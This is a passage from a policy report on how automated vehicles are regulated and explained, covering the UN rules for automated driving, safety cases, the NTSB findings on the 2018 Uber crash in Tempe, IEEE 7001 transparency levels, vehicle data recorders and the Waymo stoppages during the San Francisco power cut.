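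But the defence depends on standards, most of which do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, while the others were still in development. A quality management standard can require a company to have a procedure for checking explanations, but it is unlikely to specify what a traffic engineer needs to see on the screen.

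The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the omnibus, would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which prevents an indefinite delay. But if the standards are late again, the signal controller's maker will have to interpret Article 13 itself in December 2027 and then assess its own compliance with that interpretation.

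## The UN rules for driverless vehicles

The driverless shuttle that is exempt from most of the AI Act must still comply with vehicle law, much of which comes from the United Nations. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules for vehicles, including their brakes and headlamps. On 24 June 2026 it approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational design domain. The rules cover cars, buses, vans and lorries at SAE level 3 and above.

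The UN rules for driverless vehicles contain very few numerical limits. The manufacturer has to argue that its system is safe, and somebody else usually has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

### One set of requirements, two legal effects

The forum voted twice on the same requirements because its members belong to two overlapping treaties.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
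|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country writes it into national law |
| Check before sale | An approval authority examines the vehicle type | Depends on the country; US and Canadian manufacturers certify their own vehicles |
| Recognition abroad | Other participating countries accept the approval | None |

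CTV News reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour. The regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 countries) object, so it will very probably apply from the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about one month after the vote, which can't be right for Regulation 185. It may refer to Regulation 26, for which *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) gives a similar estimate.

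Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) expects the EU to make Regulation 185 part of its vehicle approval law soon. The shuttle's maker would then have data-recording and safety-monitoring duties that the AI Act does not impose on it directly.

The 1998 Agreement requires much less of its members. NHTSA, the US road vehicle regulator, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each country should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, or tell the forum in writing why it cannot. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the US "almost certainly will not" turn the text into regulations. China has drafted national rules that build on the UN text and add more detail, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from GlobalAutoRegs, which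 tracks vehicle regulation.

### What a manufacturer must show

The general standard requires the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on three options for a standard in British law: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

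The more specific duties are also qualitative. Sidley quotes the January 2026 draft as requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system try to make any unavoidable collision less severe. The manufacturer must use several methods to support its claim that the system meets these duties.

The manufacturer must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The system must cover the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road, and extend to suppliers. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. An audit can show that the manufacturer looks for hazards systematically, but the manufacturer could still build a car that fails to detect cyclists.

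The manufacturer also has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and show that each kind of test is credible. For simulation, it has to show how well the results match reality. The requirements are detailed enough to cover the qualifications of individual staff, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, complained to NHTSA.

All this evidence goes into the safety case, which divides the overall claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. An independent reviewer also examines the safety case, although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft does not specify whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer.

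After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report to the authorities. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, cybersecurity incidents and emergency manoeuvres among the reportable events. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, send a follow-up report within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Like EASA's guidance, the framework assumes that the software does not learn in service.

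### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in a city. One hazard is a person stepping out from between parked vans. Annex 5 of the regulation lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, which gives the company a starting point for its scenarios. The company then claims that when somebody steps out, the robotaxi will do at least as well as a competent and careful driver.

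To test that claim, the company has to decide what such a driver would have done. In the following example, the pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead. Every vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The robotaxi reacts in half a second and the human drivers in 1.2 seconds.

| Driver | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 50 km/h | 21 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h |
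| Human who keeps to 50 | 50 km/h | 30 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h |
| Human who slowed down for the vans | 30 km/h | 15 m | Stops in time |

The robotaxi does much better than the first human and much worse than the second. The claim succeeds if the safety case compares only reactions and braking, but fails if it also considers how fast a careful driver would pass a row of parked vans.

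Regulators are still working on guidance about this choice. A British proposal from May, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), mentions approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour. The first would compare the system with a model of a human, as the table does. The second would presumably involve checking whether the system does what good drivers do, such as slowing down beside parked vans. Another draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, does not presume that any approach is better than another, but manufacturers would be asked to explain the one they use. Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom to choose which human driver their system should outperform.

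If the company chooses the stricter comparison and reprograms the robotaxi to pass parked vans at 30 km/h, the car can stop in about 9 metres. To support the revised claim, the company could simulate thousands of versions of the scene with different distances, walking speeds, clothing and light. Track tests with a dummy would show whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does. Driving on public roads would show how often people step out, and whether the real cameras detect them as early as the simulated cameras do.

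The safety case then goes to the approval authority, which examines the argument and may run confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of tests would depend on the system, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor could also run the tests in simulation.

An assessor who works mainly from the manufacturer's scenarios may miss the same things as the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal from SAE International that would let assessors identify missing scenarios and ask for more evidence. An assessor could then ask about a child at dusk who is shorter than the van's bonnet. This seems to me one of the more important powers an assessor could have, because the list of scenarios determines what the rest of the safety case covers.

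### A single threshold for risk

Under the UN rules, a small shuttle and a 40-tonne lorry have to meet the same general standard, because the rules do not rank vehicles by risk. They have no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk label or aviation's five severity classes.

The rules instead account for risk through the operational design domain. A shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h on a university campus needs evidence about fewer and milder situations than a lorry on a motorway. For each vehicle, the manufacturer must consider normal driving, critical situations such as the one with the pedestrian, and failures of the system itself. This approach avoids arguments about whether software counts as a "safety component", but it doesn't specify how much more evidence the lorry needs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants the validation requirements to scale with risk.

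If a system relies on a person to take over, the rules also require it to keep checking that this person is awake and correctly seated.

The rules also classify events after they happen as "significant" or "critical" occurrences. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the thresholds in the draft were too broad, because an injury that needs "medical attention" might include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and a tow-away might follow minor damage to a sensor. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, is more concerned that reports should include the distance driven, because ten collisions in 100,000 kilometres is a much worse safety record than ten in 100 million.

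### Who gets an explanation

Most of the explanation goes to authorities. The safety case sets out why the manufacturer believes the design is safe, and the reports describe what went wrong in service. Manufacturers must also supply information for interpreting the output of the vehicle's data recorder. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, national law determines who may receive the recorder's data. These duties mostly concern development and post-operational explainability. Meeting them doesn't necessarily reveal how a neural network reached a particular decision. Japan has asked for separate work on end-to-end models, which use one network for the whole driving task.

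The draft requires vehicles to give users information about the state of the system, such as "immediate feedback" on whether an attempt to switch on automated driving succeeded. This provides only transparency. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed a requirement closer to operational explainability. If a car begins to hand over control and then cancels the handover, it would have to tell the user promptly and give the reason. A message such as "You did not take over in time" would probably be enough. The proposal would not help a robotaxi passenger who wants to know why the car braked.

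Bystanders get the least information. Japan has proposed front and rear lamps to show when a vehicle is driving itself, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of survey respondents in four countries supported making automated driving recognisable from outside the vehicle. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle licensing officials, also suggested considering a standard indicator, and it wants manufacturers to publish summaries of their safety cases. A lamp would show pedestrians that a computer is driving, but not whether it has detected them, which matters more to them.

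### Can near misses measure safety?

Serious crashes are so rare that a small fleet could drive for a long time before its crash record showed much about its safety. The European Commission has therefore proposed adding leading safety performance indicators to the UN rules. These count events, such as near misses, that tend to come before the crashes, injuries and other outcomes that lagging indicators count.

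In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of some indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. The data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded ordinary people driving their own cars. Two of the indicators were:

- Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead. It scored 0.883.
- Time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has two seconds. This indicator scored 0.832.

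The score is the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator would score 1. Headway therefore rates the crash as more dangerous in about 88 of every 100 pairs of crash and normal driving, and time to collision does so in about 83.

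These scores are decent, but an AUC of 0.883 does not mean that 88 per cent of alarms would be correct. An indicator with about this score might catch 80 per cent of crashes while also raising an alarm in 20 per cent of normal stretches. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain 100 crashes. The indicator would catch 80 of them and raise about 200,000 false alarms.

The scores also compare crashes with normal driving, so they don't show whether a fleet with more near-crashes will go on to have more crashes. A regulator would need to know this to use near misses as a warning. The timing of the measurements also matters, because the gap shrinks to zero in any collision with the vehicle ahead. An indicator that detects danger only in the last half second is far less useful than one that detects it ten seconds earlier.

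Finally, the drivers were human, and an automated system might safely follow at a distance that would be dangerous for a person. Its worst failures may also be unrelated to following distance. Neither indicator would help much with the pedestrian, who is not ahead of the car until it is almost too late. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other data, including field data. Even if the indicators work on that data, someone will still have to decide what value is acceptable.

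### The missing pass mark

The main objection to the rules as a whole, from both industry and consumer advocates, is that they set no pass mark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that nobody can currently measure whether a system matches a competent and careful driver. It adds that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many scenarios are enough, so they face an effectively infinite number of tests. Consumer Reports accepts the human comparison as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria.

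They disagree about what should follow. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, because otherwise a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members would be under review, opposes compulsory review before sale in the US. It says no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the text calls for, and that the text sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. Its alternative is strange, because the standard it wants regulators to rely on for now, the absence of unreasonable risk, has no number attached either.

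Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This was a deliberate choice, partly because the text has to suit many technologies and two systems of certification. Regulators also don't yet know enough to set strict criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation itself quotes NHTSA as saying that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist", so any number chosen now would be partly a guess.

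Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to design vehicles for those tests. If the official test had a dummy step out 25 metres ahead, the original robotaxi would stop in 21 metres and pass. It would still hit a person who stepped out 18 metres ahead, and the company would have no regulatory reason to make it slow down beside parked vans.

I.think_placeholder

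## The 2018 Tempe crash: what investigators need explained

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The broadcaster KPBS (2019) named her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to supervise it.

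The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last few seconds before the crash in unusual detail because Uber's software had logged how it classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her.

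### How the software lost track of her

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
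| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The wrong labels caused serious prediction errors because the software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. The software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and gave an unknown object no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new.

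At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would have moved about 1.4 metres towards the car's lane between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact. That movement was the best available evidence that she was crossing the road, but the software discarded it when it relabelled her as a vehicle. It kept discarding her earlier movement each time it relabelled her, until she was in front of the car.

Classifying the pedestrian correctly would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Uber had not designed its software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a path from a person's observed speed, as long as it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

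### The one-second delay

The software finally detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that false alarms would not make it brake violently. During the delay, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

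After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

Removing the delay would have made the crash less severe but would not have prevented it. The recorded speeds imply that the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed more than a second to reach its full permitted braking. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once under that limit would still have hit her at about 50 km/h. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h. The software could have prevented the crash only by acting in the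 four seconds before the delay began.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

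### The operator, and what the records could prove

The operator was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. Her last long glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds. She grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

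The safety driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her note unusual events. The tablet's log recorded no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and records from a streaming company showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Without those two records, the NTSB could not have tested her explanation, which was plausible.

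Each of the main findings depended on a different source:

| Source | What investigators learned from it |
|---|---|
| Driving system's log | The labels, predicted paths, braking delay and late alert |
| Camera facing the operator | Where she was looking, and for how long |
| Tablet log and streaming records | That her account of the last moments was wrong |
| Volvo's built-in recorders | That Uber's figures for the car's motion were consistent with an independent record |
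| Night-time visit to the road | That an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg in time |
| Interviews and company documents | How Uber supervised its operators and managed risk |

The forward camera's video was misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect her and start responding.

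The labels that Uber's software had assigned to Herzberg were harder to check. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. Volvo's recorders could confirm the car's speed but held no record of the labels. The NTSB therefore depended on the company under investigation for the most important part of the explanation. A less cooperative company could have withheld data, though there is no sign that Uber did, and the log was damaging to Uber.

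### Causes that no car records

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Further factors were Herzberg's crossing there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

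Uber's automated driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing between junctions, and operators reported encountering them, but the software did not account for such crossings. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Each car originally carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, although Uber had already caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy.

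A perfect account of the software would have explained why the car did not brake, but not why Uber relied on one unsupervised person to compensate for the software's limitations. I think the second explanation was more useful for preventing another death, because engineers expect experimental software to fail.

### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to let assessors test a system's transparency. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft sets separate transparency scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

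The draft defines transparency as the honest transfer of relevant information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient. This is much closer to explainability than to simply making information available. The requirements therefore vary by recipient. A user might get a manual at level 1 and a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3, while a certifier might get test evidence and, at higher levels, source code.

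These are the levels for investigators, in the abbreviated version for robots:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors or brakes |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and also includes high-level decisions |
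| 4 | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Uber's car seems to have met levels 1 and 2 easily. It also logged high-level decisions, such as the plan to steer around Herzberg, and at least some of the reasons for them, as labels and predicted paths. Uber's playback did roughly what level 5 requires. However, the driving system was proprietary, and the NTSB does not mention any standard format for its log. If there was none, the car fails level 3. Because each level includes the ones below it, the car would then stay at level 2 even though it met parts of the higher levels.

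Winfield and colleagues give the same grade to a fictional robot teddy bear with a data logger. They would require a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner to reach level 3. The Tempe car gave investigators far more information than the bear would have, so systems with the same grade can differ greatly. Requiring a standard log format is still reasonable, because it lets investigators read a log without the manufacturer's help.

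To assign the grade, an assessor answers yes or no to whether each of a set of features is present. The grade does not measure how often the system fails. The Tempe car, for example, logged thoroughly but was still unsafe. A car with no recorder could in principle be very safe, but if it crashed, nobody would be able to find out why.

The grade does not measure trust either, because it contains no information about what anyone believes. Better explanations may even make trust less accurate. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. They also warn against saying only that a system "complies", since it can do so by reaching level 1 for a single group, as a car would if it came with a user manual and no other explanation.

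The levels for lawyers address what went wrong at Uber more directly. In the vacuum cleaner example, they include certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, processes for ethical governance and a complete audit trail. An assessor who had asked Uber for these documents in 2017 would probably have learned more about the danger than one who inspected the car's logger.

### What the UN rules make vehicles record

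The UN rules of June 2026 require an automated vehicle to have a data storage system for automated driving. According to Sidley, the main conditions in the January draft are protection against tampering, retrieval through an electronic interface, and output in standard formats. Standard formats would remove the obstacle that probably keeps the Tempe car at level 2.

In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) set out the technical advice they gave the British government while the UN was drafting the requirements. They distinguish two kinds of record. Time-stamped flags mark individual events, such as the system taking control, asking a person to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre or detecting a serious fault. A triggering event such as a collision also starts a more detailed recording of how conditions changed over time.

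Ordinary crash recorders usually store data only when an impact is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which the new system is meant to cover. The airbags did not go off in Tempe, although some of the Volvo's modules did store data.

In April 2026 the drafters agreed that the detailed recording must include visual images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May lists the same change for the version that countries such as the US may adopt.

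In Tempe, a seven-second window would have covered everything from the first radar detection onwards, but it would have missed most of the operator's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes. Those glances showed that her distraction was habitual rather than momentary. Investigators would also have had to treat the images with the same caution as Uber's dark video, because a camera does not record what a person at the wheel could have seen.

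The labels would have mattered more than the images. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK made a proposal about recording "detected objects", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). The details of such a requirement matter because if a recorder stored only Herzberg's position, investigators would know that the car had detected her but not why it expected her to stay out of its way. They would also need the label and predicted path at each moment, including every change.

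### What a court needs

Courts, unlike accident investigators, have to decide who is responsible. American law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, so the parties have to establish the facts again from the underlying records.

Chen and Hynd argue that the new recorder will help by showing who was in control. In Great Britain, if the automated system was driving at the time of an incident, the company responsible for it would be liable instead of the person on board.

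In the Tempe crash, the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automated system off. A record of the car's status only at the moment of impact would therefore have listed a human driver, although the software had controlled the car until the operator took the wheel. Accurate time stamps solve that problem, but a court would also need training records and company policies to decide what the operator should have been doing and whether Uber was reasonable to rely on her.

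A court may also need to know whether the design was defective. An expert witness could use Uber's log to identify the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and explain what would have happened without it. This argument depends on the software having an identifiable rule.

### When there are no labels to log

The first part of Uber's software detected and labelled objects, the second predicted their paths, and the third planned the car's movement. Engineers had to define what each part passed to the next, which gave them meaningful data to log.

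An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single network that turns camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, into a planned path or driving commands. Developers train it on the driving task as a whole, so it does not have to produce the label "bicycle" as an intermediate step. A recorder could store all the millions of intermediate numbers the network computes, but no engineer has assigned them a meaning.

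If such a model had been driving in Tempe, investigators would have had the images and a planned path that ran straight on until it was too late. The model might have failed to detect Herzberg, detected her but expected her to stop, or predicted her path correctly but given too little weight to the danger. Each fault needs a different repair, but the recorded output would look the same for all three.

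Japan raised the problem with the UN working group in a paper dated 3 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan accepts that end-to-end systems have advantages, such as responding more flexibly to traffic and relying less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. But it is concerned that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

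Japan proposes three steps:

1. Identify the main issues that end-to-end driving raises.
2. Discuss and organise them, including whether these systems need requirements of their own.
3. Consider specific amendments to the rules.

This is a plan for a discussion and does not yet specify what a vehicle should record. The group's next work programme covers 2026 to 2028, so companies may well have many end-to-end vehicles on the road before any amendment applies to them.

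### Replay, added outputs and written reasons

Replaying the recorded sensor data through the software is one of several ways engineers could try to recover the missing explanation. Uber did this after the crash, using a version of its software from September 2018. According to Uber's results, as reported by the NTSB, the newer version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before it.

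That result is encouraging about the new software but does little to explain why the old version failed, because Uber had changed several things at once. Uber also ran the test itself.

Investigators learn more from replay when they keep the model fixed and change the scene. They could remove the bicycle, brighten the street or move the pedestrian to a marked crossing, and see whether the model brakes. If removing the bicycle makes it brake, the bicycle contributed to the failure. This method needs no labels, and it tests a possible cause directly instead of relying on an explanation.

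Replaying the crash through the driving model has practical limits. Investigators need the exact version of the model, its inputs as it received them, and anything it had retained from earlier moments. Compressed images from a recorder may differ too much from the original inputs. If investigators edit a scene, the network may react to unnatural traces of the editing. Once the replayed car brakes, the remaining images no longer match its position, so investigators have to continue in a simulator.

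Another option is to train the model to produce labels and predicted paths alongside its driving commands. These outputs would be easy to log and would look much like Uber's records. But the model could label a pedestrian correctly while its steering relied on something else. Developers could force the steering to depend only on the labels, but that would rebuild the chain and give up some of the flexibility that made the single model attractive.

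Written reasons are the easiest to understand and probably the weakest evidence. A model that learns from human commentary can produce "slowing for a cyclist" because people often write this in similar scenes, whether or not the cyclist affected its braking. Winfield and colleagues report that some of the people drafting IEEE 7001 feared that a system-generated explanation would add its own errors to the record.

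The operator's account of using the tablet was clear, relevant and easy to believe, but investigators rejected it because they had a separate log. The nearest equivalent to that log for checking a model's written reason is an edited replay. If the written reason for slowing is a cyclist, investigators can remove the cyclist from the replay and see whether the model still slows down. They can test an added label in a similar way.

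Written reasons and added outputs could therefore help investigators decide where to look, but investigators would still need replay to find out whether the stated cause was the real one. Regulators could prepare for replay without waiting for better explanation methods by requiring manufacturers to keep every released version of a model and, after a serious crash, the complete original sensor data. Regulators would also have to give investigators a way to run the replay without relying on the manufacturer.

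## The San Francisco power cut: robotaxis that depend on remote help

Investigators could explain the Tempe crash by examining one car, its operator and the company that ran it, but the San Francisco disruption involved many cars at once. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked streets across the city. Many had stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for advice from remote staff, as their designers intended. Waiting was reasonable for any one car, but too many cars were waiting for the same few people.

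### What happened that evening

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid robotaxi rides, that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it stays stopped until someone answers.

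According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer them.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also submitted on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

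| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. |
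| 17:43 | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so the queue does not explain every obstruction.

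Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of about two per car. California defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transport authority, both reported this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

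Waymo adds that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure does not account for how long each car was stopped, so a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes before driving away would count the same as one that waited for two. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car.

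The city's records are incomplete too, because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car had blocked a public transport vehicle. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers that evening needed a simple explanation of whether a car was about to move or somebody had to push it out of the way. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor eventually called Waymo himself to ask it to "get the cars off the road immediately".

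### Four kinds of remote support

The remote staff in San Francisco were helping the cars, not driving them, although people often describe all remote help as "remote control". A British paper to the UN working group on automated driving, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four kinds of support. The last column of the table shows what losing the connection would mean for each.

| Type | What the remote person does | If the connection fails |
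|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Gives information or advice while the car keeps driving itself | The car has to decide alone, or stop and wait |
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | Nobody is driving, so the car needs an immediate fallback |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them | The company no longer knows where its cars are or what they are doing |
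| Remote termination | Disables automated driving until somebody lifts the order | The order does not arrive, and a faulty car may keep driving |

Remote assistance includes confirming that a car may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that its agents answer specific questions from the car, do not monitor it continuously, and give advice that the car may reject.

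In practice, the line between remote help and remote driving is less clear. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some of Waymo's American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, although Waymo said this had never happened outside training. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American companies.

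Bad advice from a remote agent can be dangerous even if the car does all the driving. All seven companies told the senator's office that their cars would not follow unsafe advice. But the report cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. To investigate such a case, someone would need a record of what the agent could see, the car's request and the agent's reply, in addition to a log of the car's own sensors and decisions.

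### How one outage overwhelms the help

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several things that a safety analysis treated as independent. The power cut put out the traffic lights, which led to more requests for remote help from the cars. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), it also disrupted mobile phone networks. That disruption could have made the help harder to deliver.

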